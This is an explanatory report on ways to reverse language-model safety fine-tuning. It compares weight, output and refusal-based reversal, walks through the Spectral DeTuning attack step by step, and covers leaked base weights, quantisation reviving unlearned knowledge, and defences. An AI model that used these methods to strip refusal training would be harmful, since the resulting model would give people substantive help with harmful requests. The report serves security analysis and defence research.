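# Restoring the weights versus restoring the behaviour: two ways of reversing safety fine-tuning

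## What does it mean to reverse safety fine-tuning?

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training in which developers teach it to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. It happens after the model has acquired most of its knowledge and fluency, and it adjusts the same numbers, called weights, that hold that knowledge. Anyone with a copy of the weights can adjust them again. An attacker can either recover the weights as they were before safety fine-tuning or keep changing the safe model until it complies, which gives it weights that no earlier version had. Both results can be described as a model with its "alignment removed", even though their weights differ.

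### How a model comes to refuse

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the units of a neural network. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software uses those probabilities to pick the tokens that make up the answer. Training adjusts the weights, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment.

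Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and this stage uses most of the training data. The resulting base model is fluent and well-informed but has not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. The next stage is instruction tuning, usually done as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on sample requests paired with good answers. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judgements determine a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward and adjusts the weights directly from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

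The later stages use much less data than pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used 22.4 terabytes of text for pretraining, then 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for the last round of reinforcement learning.

The model learns to refuse from these later examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested five successive checkpoints of the smallest OLMo 2 model on 60 harmful prompts. The base model almost never refused, while the SFT checkpoint and the three after it refused nearly every prompt.

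Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and many developers use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the correction has only 131,072 numbers to train. After training, the developer can add BA to W and publish the sum W′, which has the same shape as W and runs at the same speed. W′ alone is not enough to determine W and BA, just as the number 10 is not enough to determine which two numbers were added to get it.

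An attacker's options depend on how the developer releases the resulting model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo an open release. With a closed model, customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. Some developers also sell access to fine-tuning, which lets customers supply training examples and use the altered model without holding its weights.

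### Three things a reversal can restore

Reversing safety fine-tuning can mean recovering the model's exact earlier weights, reproducing its earlier outputs in general, or restoring only its earlier readiness to answer harmful requests. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) present a method of the first kind, Spectral DeTuning, which compares several LoRA-tuned models to try to recover the exact weights. They contrast it with earlier attacks on aligned models, which they say tried to restore what the model could do before fine-tuning, a description that covers both the second and third kinds.

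Reversing safety fine-tuning can mean three things. In this report, the pre-alignment checkpoint is the set of weights saved just before the safety stage, and the aligned checkpoint is the set saved after it. Weight-level reversal recovers the pre-alignment weights to within a tiny error. Distribution-level reversal makes the model's outputs match those of the pre-alignment checkpoint in general, on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, even if the weights differ. Behaviour-level reversal makes the aligned model comply with harmful requests, even if its weights and other outputs don't match those of the pre-alignment checkpoint.

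| Kind of reversal | What must match the pre-alignment checkpoint | Measure | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-level | The weights | Distance between the two sets of weights | Downloadable weights, for example of several models tuned from one source |
| Distribution-level | The outputs, on prompts of every kind | Divergence between the two output distributions | Downloadable weights or a fine-tuning service, and earlier outputs to check against |
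| Behaviour-level | Nothing: harmful requests only have to get answers | Refusal rate | Downloadable weights or a fine-tuning service |

The table includes the fine-tuning service because closed models are vulnerable too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several cases of researchers undoing the safety training of downloadable models, and one of researchers removing a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning interface.

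Each measure can mislead. For weight distance, Horwitz and colleagues count an attack as successful when the differences between the recovered and original matrices, summed over the layers, fall below a chosen threshold ε. This threshold has to be chosen carefully because fine-tuning changes the weights so little. In their experiment with DPO on Mistral 7B, a widely used open model, the mean squared difference between the aligned versions and the weights the attack aimed to recover was only around 10⁻¹⁰, so a typical weight was off by about 0.00001. That small difference accounted for the whole effect of the preference training. The attack reduced the mean squared difference to about 10⁻²². A claim to have restored the weights "almost exactly" therefore means little unless the reader knows how far the aligned model was from them before the attack.

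The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two models' outputs differ. If the earlier model gives an answer y the probability P(y) and the altered model gives it Q(y), the divergence is the sum over all answers of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody can compute it over every possible prompt, so researchers sample prompts or use a proxy. Horwitz and colleagues, for instance, compared the meaning of the texts that the original and recovered models produced on 100 prompts. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also focuses on outputs, since its definition of "inverse alignment" requires closeness in behaviour and distribution but not in weights.

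The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. It is probably the easiest of the measures to misread. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use a related figure, the unsafe rate, which counts only answers that give substantive help with the harmful request. They stress that it depends on the prompts, the judge (usually another language model) and the way the model is run. The OLMo 3 base model had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. If it resembles the small OLMo 2 base model that Labunets tested, it refused very little, and most of the other 61% was text that neither declined nor helped. A compliance rate calculated as 100% minus the refusal rate can therefore overstate how much harmful help a model gives.

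Measuring weight distance or output divergence requires the earlier checkpoint, or at least its outputs, for comparison. An attacker who has neither can still measure the refusal rate, and so can tell that the model now complies, but not how much else has changed.

The table leaves out prompt-only jailbreaks, which are prompts, such as a role-play or a string of odd characters, that get a harmful answer out of an aligned model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, separate such "input-space" attacks from model tampering, which alters the weights or the internal activations (the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer). A jailbreak prompt does not reverse safety fine-tuning, because the weights stay the same and the next person to ask the same thing in plain words still gets a refusal.

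### Why the implications run one way

Exact weight-level reversal also restores the model's output distribution and its expected refusal rate. Two models with the same architecture and weights perform the same calculation, so they assign the same probabilities to every output. A refusal rate is the share of outputs that are refusals, so two models with the same output distribution have the same expected refusal rate. This holds only if everything outside the weights is also the same. Latif and colleagues switched the "thinking" mode of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on and off without changing the weights. The unsafe rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter version rose from 31.7% with thinking off to 40.8% with it on.

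Neither implication holds in reverse. The smallest two-layer network multiplies its input x by one weight and then multiplies the result by another, so it computes 6x whether its weights are (2, 3) or (3, 2). Both weights differ, but no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two versions apart. If the pre-alignment checkpoint was (2, 3) and an attacker arrives at (3, 2), the attacker has restored the outputs perfectly but not the weights.

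The toy example is one case of a general rule for two linear layers W₁ and W₂, given in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025): multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix g and W₂ by its inverse leaves their product unchanged, since (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) = W₂W₁. In the toy, g is 1.5. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, have similar symmetries. Reordering the hidden units in a feed-forward layer, along with the weights that lead in and out of them, leaves the layer's computation exactly the same. Ten hidden units already allow 3,628,800 orderings, and real layers have thousands of units. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that each layer can be reordered independently of the others, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds rotations of the main channel that carries information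 between layers. Matching outputs, however closely they match, therefore cannot prove that the old weights are back, though this doesn't mean that an attacker who retrains an aligned model will arrive at an equivalent copy of the earlier one.

The same toy network shows why the qualifier "up to a tiny error" matters. The weights (0.001, 6000) also compute 6x, but changing the first weight by 0.001, to 0.002, makes the network compute 12x. So weights can be far apart and give identical outputs, or very close and give outputs that differ by a factor of two. Horwitz and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a real model. Their DPO experiment on Mistral reached the smallest weight error of any they tried, but the recovered model's text matched the original's only once they had eight fine-tuned models to work from. Identical weights guarantee identical outputs, but if the weights are only nearly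 equal, the outputs need to be checked by running the model.

Equal compliance is even weaker evidence of equal outputs. Suppose that the earlier model opens its answer to some harmful request with "Sure" half the time and "First" the other half, while an altered model opens with "Sure" nine times in ten and "First" otherwise. Both always go on to help, so both refusal rates are zero. Yet the divergence between their distributions of opening words is about 0.51, measured with natural logarithms, for the first word of this one answer alone. The altered model might also have become worse at arithmetic or lost its ability to use French without any change in its refusal rate. Behaviour-level attacks can therefore restore compliance without restoring the earlier model's outputs, whether they retrain the model on compliant answers or use refusal ablation, an edit that stops the weights from producing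 the internal signal behind refusal.

### Which earlier checkpoint?

"Pre-alignment" could refer to any of several points in the training of most current models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes development as a sequence of stages, each of which starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. *Rufus-Air* (2026) sets out a recipe with eight such stages after the base model. The order also varies between models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, went from SFT to reinforcement learning to DPO and then through a final alignment stage. The checkpoint before DPO has therefore already been through reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5, but not in OLMo 2. Some developers publish a checkpoint for every training stage, as was done for Instella-MoE (*Instella-MoE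 Technical Report*, 2026).

Even when weights are restored exactly, the safety of the resulting model depends on which checkpoint is restored, as measurements of OLMo 3 by Latif and colleagues show. The final conversational model had an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench. Exactly undoing all its post-training would give the base model, which had a rate of 39.0%. Undoing only DPO and reinforcement learning would give the SFT checkpoint, which at 3.0% was slightly safer than the final model. The gap between the SFT checkpoint and the final model was wider on AILuminate, a second set of harmful requests, where their unsafe rates were 4.8% and 9.8% respectively.

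Horwitz and colleagues report two results for Mistral, one for the supervised stage and one for the DPO stage. Recovering the weights from before DPO gives a model that is still instruction-tuned, so an attacker who wants the base model must also undo the supervised stage.

Even the base model may have had some safety training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last stretch of pretraining contained either ordinary web text or safety data. Later preference training reduced refusal by 9.1 percentage points in the web-text models and 6.8 in the safety-data models. The effect of the safety data persisted through the later training stages, and an attacker who recovered those base weights exactly would recover that effect too.

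## How can the exact earlier weights be computed from published models?

Several merged LoRA models tuned from the same weights may be enough to determine those weights, though a single model is not. Each model adds a different low-rank correction to the same unknown starting matrix. Spectral DeTuning (Horwitz et al., ICML 2024) uses this to compute a hidden checkpoint from the published models.

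Suppose that a developer keeps a model's weights private, tunes it several times with LoRA, merges each correction into the weights and publishes the merged models. The attacker has all the published models and assumes that they share a source, but has neither the source nor the separate LoRA matrices B and A. For any one weight matrix, published model number i contains

W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the hidden source and Mᵢ is the correction BᵢAᵢ. The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are independent of one another. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096, but if B is only 16 columns wide, every row of the correction is a mixture of the same 16 rows, so its rank is at most 16.

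The attack looks for one shared matrix W* and a separate low-rank correction for each published model that together reproduce the published matrices as closely as possible:

minimise Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W* + Mᵢ)‖², with the rank of each Mᵢ at most r

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries, so a total of zero means a perfect fit. The limit on rank is necessary because without it, the attacker could choose any W* and let the corrections make up the difference.

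The attacker can do the calculation without training data and without running the model. Each weight matrix is recovered separately, so many machines can share the work. Horwitz and colleagues report that a cluster of desktop graphics cards can recover Mistral 7B in under five minutes. Matrices that LoRA did not change are identical in all the published models, so the attacker can copy them.

### From the average to the source

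Finding W* and all the corrections at once is difficult, because a search can get stuck at an answer that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. But an exact formula gives the best corrections when W* is known, and another gives the best W* when the corrections are known. Spectral DeTuning alternates between these two formulas.

The method starts with the average of the published matrices as its guess for W*. It subtracts this guess from each published matrix and applies a singular value decomposition (SVD) to each difference. An SVD writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size, and keeping the r largest pieces gives the closest possible matrix of rank r. These truncated matrices become the new corrections. The method then subtracts each correction from its published matrix, averages the results to get a better guess for W*, and repeats.

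An invented example, not from the paper, shows how the estimate converges to the source. The source is a hidden 3×3 matrix with three published versions. The first version adds 1 to the first diagonal entry, the second to the second, and the third to the third. The average of the versions is the source plus 1/3 in each diagonal entry. Subtracting this average from the first version leaves 2/3 in the first diagonal entry and −1/3 in the other two. The largest rank-one piece is the 2/3, so that becomes the estimated correction. Removing it from the first version leaves the source plus 1/3 in the first diagonal entry. Doing the same for the other two versions and averaging the three results gives the source plus 1/9 in each diagonal entry. The next round reduces the error to 1/27, and after ten rounds it is below 0.00001.

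Real corrections overlap and have much higher ranks, which makes the alternation slower and less accurate. Horwitz and colleagues therefore added a rank scheduler. It allows only very low-rank corrections at first, so that the method finds the largest changes first, and raises the limit whenever progress stalls. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, over 95% of the matrices reached a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or lower with the scheduler, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

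The scheduler needs a rank at which to stop, which the attacker can estimate from the published models. Subtracting one model from another cancels the source and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two corrections' ranks. If the pairwise differences between three models have ranks 40, 72 and 96, and each is the maximum possible for its pair, the corrections must have ranks 8, 32 and 64. Horwitz and colleagues look for the smallest ranks consistent with every pair, which gave the right answer in all of the hundreds of combinations they tried. The same subtraction reveals a model from a different source, because its difference from the others has full rank.

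### How many models are enough?

A perfect fit does not guarantee the right source. Another invented example makes this concrete. Write a 2×2 matrix as its two rows with a semicolon between them, and let the hidden source be (5, 2; 3, 4). One published version adds 1 to the top-left entry and the other adds 1 to the bottom-right:

- Version 1: (6, 2; 3, 4)
- Version 2: (5, 2; 3, 5)

If the attacker has only version 1, subtracting any rank-one matrix from it gives a possible source, so one version is not enough to identify the true source. With both versions, the attacker also knows their difference, (1, 0; 0, −1). The true corrections produce this difference as (1, 0; 0, 0) minus (0, 0; 0, 1). But (1, 1; 0, 0) minus (0, 1; 0, 1) gives the same difference, and both of those matrices also have rank one. Subtracting each from its version gives (5, 1; 3, 4) as the source, which is wrong but fits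 both published versions. Any number in the source's top-right entry would fit.

A third version can remove the ambiguity. In the extended example, the matrices have a third row and column, and the third version adds 1 to the third diagonal entry. If the false source were right, the third correction would need a 1 in that entry and another in the second column of the top row. Those two rows are independent, so the correction would have rank two, above the limit of one. Every 2×2 determinant inside a rank-one matrix is zero, and applying this condition to the three corrections rules out every other false source.

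An attacker who has only two versions cannot determine the exact earlier weights, even if the matrices are larger. If two corrections of rank r have no directions in common, splitting their difference back into the two corrections leaves 2r² numbers undetermined. At rank 64, that is 8,192 for each weight matrix.

Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*, studied nearly the same objective, but to train a model that adapts easily to new tasks. They proved that if the corrections point in independent directions, the true source is the only perfect fit for three or more tuned models, whatever the rank of the corrections. With two models, there can be infinitely many perfect fits. They also proved that plain averaging leaves an error whose rank grows with the number of models. Their theorems cover linear models with symmetric corrections, which LoRA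 does not normally produce, so they indicate what Spectral DeTuning can do but do not guarantee it.

Horwitz and colleagues used between 5 and 12 models in their main experiments, well above the minimum of three, partly because a unique answer can still be hard to find. Block and colleagues showed that with two models, a suitable local search always reaches a perfect fit, but it may not be the correct one. With three or more, they could construct corrections that made the search stop at a poor answer, although this almost never happened in their random trials.

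High-rank corrections are also harder to separate from the source. Horwitz and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer (ViT), an image classifier. In one set of runs, the mean squared error rose from about 10⁻¹⁵·⁶ at rank 8 to 10⁻¹³·⁵ at rank 16 and 10⁻⁴·⁸ at rank 32, which is hardly better than using a tuned model unchanged. In a second set, the error at rank 32 was 10⁻⁹·⁶. The appendix labels both sets as using five models, but the gap is so large that one label is probably wrong.

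Recovering the weights is also harder when the corrections resemble each other, because each additional model then adds less new information. The Mistral versions were similar because each was trained on a random 80% of the same dataset. Averaging 12 of the instruction-tuned versions cut the mean squared error to about a quarter, but it would have fallen to about a twelfth if their corrections had been unrelated.

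### Results on LoWRA Bench

To measure how well such attacks work, Horwitz and colleagues built LoWRA Bench, which has 15 LoRA-tuned versions for each of four cases: ViT, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mistral 7B after SFT, and Mistral 7B after DPO. It contains 544 source matrices and over 8,000 tuned ones. In each experiment, they ran the attack on a random subset of the versions and repeated this ten times with new subsets. They compared the results with two simple alternatives, using one tuned version unchanged and averaging all the versions in the subset.

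| Source and tuning | Versions used | Weight error, one version | Weight error, average | Weight error, Spectral DeTuning | Output distance, one version | Output distance, Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, image classification | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Stable Diffusion, image styles | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 | 0.514 | 0.009 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 | −1.0 (log) | −9.3 (log) |
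| Mistral 7B, DPO | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 | −3.1 (log) | −14.7 (log) |

Weight error is the base-ten logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over the matrices, so a drop of one means an error ten times smaller. The output distances use a different measure for each kind of model, so only figures for the same kind are comparable. For the ViT, the measure is the distance between internal activations. For Stable Diffusion, it is the visible difference between images made from the same 100 captions. For Mistral, it is the logarithm of the difference in meaning between texts written for the same 100 prompts.

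Spectral DeTuning came far closer to the original model than either alternative in all four cases. For Mistral after SFT, a typical weight in the recovered model was about 8,000 times closer to its original value than the same weight in a tuned version. Averaging reduced the output distance only from 0.1 to 0.05 for the ViT and from 0.514 to 0.482 for Stable Diffusion.

The attack also worked on a more varied set of six Stable Diffusion versions, with ranks from 8 to 100. The weight error was −14.5 and the image distance was 0.073, compared with 0.307 for the average. The images were less faithful than in the main experiment, but much closer to the original than those from averaging.

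The SFT result for Mistral is less reliable than its average text distance of −9.3 suggests, because the standard deviation across the ten repetitions was 6.9. Some sets of 12 versions probably gave almost the same text as the original model, while others clearly did not.

Averaging logarithms can also hide matrices that the attack failed to recover. If 95 of 100 matrices had a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁸ and the other five had an error of 10⁻⁷, the benchmark's score would be −17.5, but the logarithm of the ordinary average error would be −8.3. Horwitz and colleagues chose the logarithmic score so that a few failures would not dominate it. That makes sense for comparing methods, but a few badly recovered matrices could still change what a model writes.

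A real attacker would not have the hidden source to compare against, so they could judge the result only by how well the estimated source and corrections fit the published models. In a Stable Diffusion run, this fit had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error. But the fit is a reliable guide only if there are enough models, since the false source in the two-version example above also fitted perfectly.

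### Which checkpoint did the DPO experiment recover?

The DPO experiment on Mistral aimed to recover the base model, although the checkpoint just before DPO is usually an instruction-tuned model. According to their appendix, Horwitz and colleagues first made 15 instruction-tuned models and then trained each one further with DPO, so the last weights that all 15 final models shared were those of the base model. The benchmark's data card, Hugging Face's *LoWRA-Bench*, lists the base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, as the source for both the SFT and the DPO cases.

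The benchmark's DPO versions were much closer to the base model than its SFT versions, with a mean squared difference about 17 times smaller. This is unexpected, because a model that has been through SFT and then DPO should be roughly as far from the base model as one that has been through SFT alone, or further. The most likely explanation is that the DPO versions consist of the base weights plus the DPO correction, without the SFT correction. The sample code on the data card is consistent with this, since it rebuilds each version as the base model plus a single LoRA correction.

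If this is right, the experiment is good evidence that Spectral DeTuning can remove corrections as small as those made by DPO, but it did not test the attack on finished chat models that had gone through both SFT and DPO. The combined corrections from the two stages could have a rank of 128, twice that of either stage alone, and higher ranks made recovery harder for the ViT. The SFT experiment shows more clearly that the attack can recover a base model.

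### How far does the attack reach?

Mistral AI had already published the base model, so Horwitz and colleagues could check the weights they recovered, but they exposed no secret. A real attack would need a developer who withholds the pre-alignment checkpoint, aligns the model with LoRA and publishes several merged versions. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no foundation model released this way, but they noted that developers were releasing models in several versions and increasingly using LoRA to train leading models, and that these two trends might combine.

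Their Stable Diffusion versions came from Civitai, a public marketplace for LoRA models, and the authors describe this as recovery "in the wild". Outsiders did make these corrections for their own purposes, but the benchmark supplies them as separate B and A matrices, which its users must merge with the source. Someone who publishes only B and A expects users to have the source model already, so an attacker has nothing to recover. The threat arises when a developer publishes merged weights and keeps the source private.

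The attack can recover only the last weights that all the versions share. Suppose a developer does safety fine-tuning once, then uses LoRA to make chat, coding and mathematics versions of the aligned checkpoint. All three contain the same safety change, so the attack cannot separate it from the rest of the shared weights. Spectral DeTuning would return the aligned checkpoint, which still refuses harmful requests. To recover the pre-alignment checkpoint, the attacker needs versions that were safety-trained separately and whose weight changes differ enough.

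The method does not work for full fine-tuning, in which training can change every weight freely. The corrections may then have full rank, so every possible source fits the published models perfectly. Horwitz and colleagues left this case open and called it probably the hardest.

Rounding could be another obstacle. The sample code from Hugging Face merges the corrections in 32-bit precision, but developers often publish weights in 16-bit formats. In one common format, bfloat16, values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, while the DPO corrections changed a typical weight by only about 0.00001. Rounding could therefore erase many of the changes and enlarge others, and these errors would not follow the low-rank pattern that the attack relies on. An attacker might still get close to the earlier weights, but the benchmark does not test how close.

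Little work seems to have followed up on the attack. No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend it to full fine-tuning or reduce the number of models it needs. The Hebrew University's undated record for Horwitz and colleagues' paper lists one citation in Scopus, which can miss preprints. Some of the same researchers went on to write *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the amount of data used to train a LoRA model, not its source weights.

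In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but they suggested that developers might change how they train models so that an attacker would need an impractical number of them. At least one later defence, *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), addresses the attack directly. It removes the largest low-rank pieces from a model's weights before the model is put on a user's device. The missing pieces go into the LoRA corrections, and secure hardware holds the keys needed to use them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Spectral DeTuning failed to recover the original weights even when given more corrections. Two simpler schemes, one with a random key and one with a key taken from the correction itself, did not stop the attack.

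Ahn and colleagues designed this protection for companies that want to keep control of models on customers' phones. It does not suit an open-weight release, where everyone receives a complete working model and there is no key to withhold.

Model owners could scramble the weights with a secret matrix, but *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) describes an attack on this kind of protection. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a scrambled model is almost the same as a scrambled copy of its public base model. The attacker can therefore look for the transformation that aligns the scrambled weights with the base model's, and use it to unscramble the fine-tuned weights. This attack recovers a fine-tuned model from a known base model, the reverse of Spectral DeTuning. If the base model is secret, the attacker has nothing to align the scrambled weights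 with, but whether scrambling would protect the base model from Spectral DeTuning is untested.

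## When is the earlier checkpoint available without computing it?

An attacker doesn't need Spectral DeTuning if they can download or steal the earlier weights. Compressing the aligned model might also recover something close to the earlier one, because compression rounds the weights, which can erase small changes.

### Base weights that developers publish

Many developers publish base weights alongside aligned ones. In 2025, Google did so for Gemma 3, Meta for Llama 4 and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3.1. Recovering one of these base models adds no risk, since anyone can already download it.

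The availability of base weights also varies within model families. Alibaba released them for most sizes of Qwen3 but not for the largest. The documentation for *Kimi K2*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, lists a base version and a post-trained version. For its successor, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* (2026) listed a single planned download and no base model, but that list predates the release.

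OpenAI did not release the base weights of gpt-oss, its open-weight model family of August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, both already trained to reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Spectral DeTuning cannot recover the base weights, because it compares several fine-tuned versions of the same model and OpenAI released only one version of each size.

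Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech, published a substitute for the smaller base model, made by training a small LoRA correction on ordinary web text. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), Morris said he had recovered the base model's output distribution "with some error", but not its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error directly, because the real base model is secret.

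If a developer does its safety training in the last stage and publishes only the base and final chat models, the pre-alignment checkpoint is the instruction-tuned model in between, which stays private. Recovering it would give an attacker a model they couldn't download, though perhaps not a more harmful one, since the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 was no less safe than the final model. Instella-MoE's developers published every stage, so its intermediate checkpoints can be downloaded.

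### Theft and leaks

A developer who withholds a checkpoint will probably still keep a copy, since later training may start from it. Anyone who obtains that file has the exact weights, and the only obstacle to stealing it is the developer's security. Unlike Spectral DeTuning, theft doesn't require several related models, and it works equally well if the developer used full fine-tuning.

Base weights have leaked before. Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and early the next month someone posted the weights online. Meta had not released an aligned version of those models, so the leak did not reverse any safety training. A developer might not notice or announce the theft of an old checkpoint, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that such thefts never happen.

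### How rounding can erase a change

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so software rounds it to the nearest one available. If the available values are a step Δ apart, the rounded weight is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

Suppose the step is 0.1 and safety training moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both numbers round to 0.5, so this weight is the same in the compressed aligned model and the compressed original. If this happened to every weight, the two compressed models would be identical, and compression would have undone the training.

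Whether rounding erases the change depends on the number of bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the step is the largest weight in a block divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits, so a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit step. In the example, the 8-bit step would be 0.00625, and the two weights would round to 0.51875 and 0.5375, so most of the change would remain.

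Even a successful reversal of this kind would produce only a compressed copy of the earlier model, not the earlier weights to within a tiny error. The rounding usually moves the weights much further than the training did. With a step of 0.01, rounding shifts a weight by about 0.0025 on average, while the DPO training in the Mistral experiment shifted a typical weight by about 0.00001.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) counted how many weights round to the same value before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Their model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that had learned a set of BBC news articles. Unlearning changed the weights by about 0.00003 on average and left 83% of them exactly as they were.

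| Precision | Share of weights with the same rounded value before and after unlearning |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 83–87% |
| 8 bits | about 99% |
| 4 bits | 99.94–100% |

If the lower 4-bit figure holds across the whole model, about 4 million weights still differ, each by at least one full step. Mishra and Mehreen used a single step size for a whole matrix or for the whole model. The model-wide step was 0.268 at 4 bits. Common 4-bit formats set a separate step for each small group of weights, for example 64. These steps are much smaller, so more of the changes remain after rounding.

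There is a more basic reason why a high overlap does not prove that the training has vanished: a small change can move a weight across a rounding boundary if the weight is already close to it. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the step as a threshold that a change must exceed. Take five weights of 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, which all round to 0.5 when the step is 0.1. Adding 0.02 to each leaves four of them at 0.5 and pushes the last up to 0.6. The average change after rounding is 0.1 divided by five, or 0.02, the same as before rounding. When weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, rounding preserves the average change but concentrates it in a few weights and adds a lot of noise. Only an experiment can show whether the trained behaviour survives that noise.

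### What came back after unlearning

Zhang and colleagues ran such experiments on models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They applied several unlearning methods, compressed the resulting models and tested how much of the text the models could still reproduce or answer questions about. Most of the methods made the unwanted text less likely while training the model to keep its other abilities.

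The table gives one such method's scores on the novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| The same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

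At full precision, the model after unlearning scored about the same as one that had never trained on the novels. Rounding its weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits brought back most of the text. Two other 4-bit methods, which use sample texts to choose the rounded values, gave similar results on the news articles.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average across the methods that protected the model's other abilities, 21% of the targeted knowledge remained at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. They give no average for 8 bits. Dividing each of their published scores by the original model's score at the same precision, then averaging the results, gives about 23% at full precision, 25% at 8 bits and 86% at 4 bits.

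These percentages depend heavily on the choice of comparison. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 54% of the knowledge was present at 4 bits on the news articles, up from 13% at full precision. Its table repeats the scores of Zhang and colleagues, and the 54% matches the average score for reproducing text divided by that of the uncompressed original. Compression had cut the original's score from 58.4 to 34.2, so a compressed model could not have regained everything. The 54% figure is more relevant to an attacker who wants the original abilities back.

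The effect is also not universal. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, tried the same family of unlearning methods on the same benchmark. Two methods reduced reproduction of the novels to zero at full precision, and it stayed at zero at 4 bits. Two others roughly halved the reproduction score, and rounding to 4 bits lowered it further, to about 40 out of 100. The two sets of results probably differ because of how the researchers tuned the unlearning, which suggests that recovery depends on the details of the original training.

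Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to weights that round to the same values as they did before unlearning. Wang and colleagues argue that unlearning finds a narrow region of weights in which the knowledge stays hidden, and that a small disturbance pushes the model out of it. If Wang and colleagues are right, random noise of the same size as the rounding error should also bring the knowledge back, whereas it should not do so reliably if recovery depends on the shared rounded values.

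### Making unlearning survive compression

Most proposed fixes make the training changes larger and confine them to fewer parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 by training only the most relevant modules, at a higher learning rate. This lowered the 4-bit score for the method in the table above from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also reduced the model's knowledge of related material it was supposed to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5.

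The fixes from 2026 vary in how well they work:

- Abitante and colleagues put the unlearning into LoRA corrections and merged these before compression. In their best case, the model's score on questions about the novels was zero at both full precision and 4 bits.
- Wang and colleagues simulated rounding during training and changed only selected layers. With one method, the 4-bit score on questions about the news articles fell from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 of a compressed model that had never trained on them.
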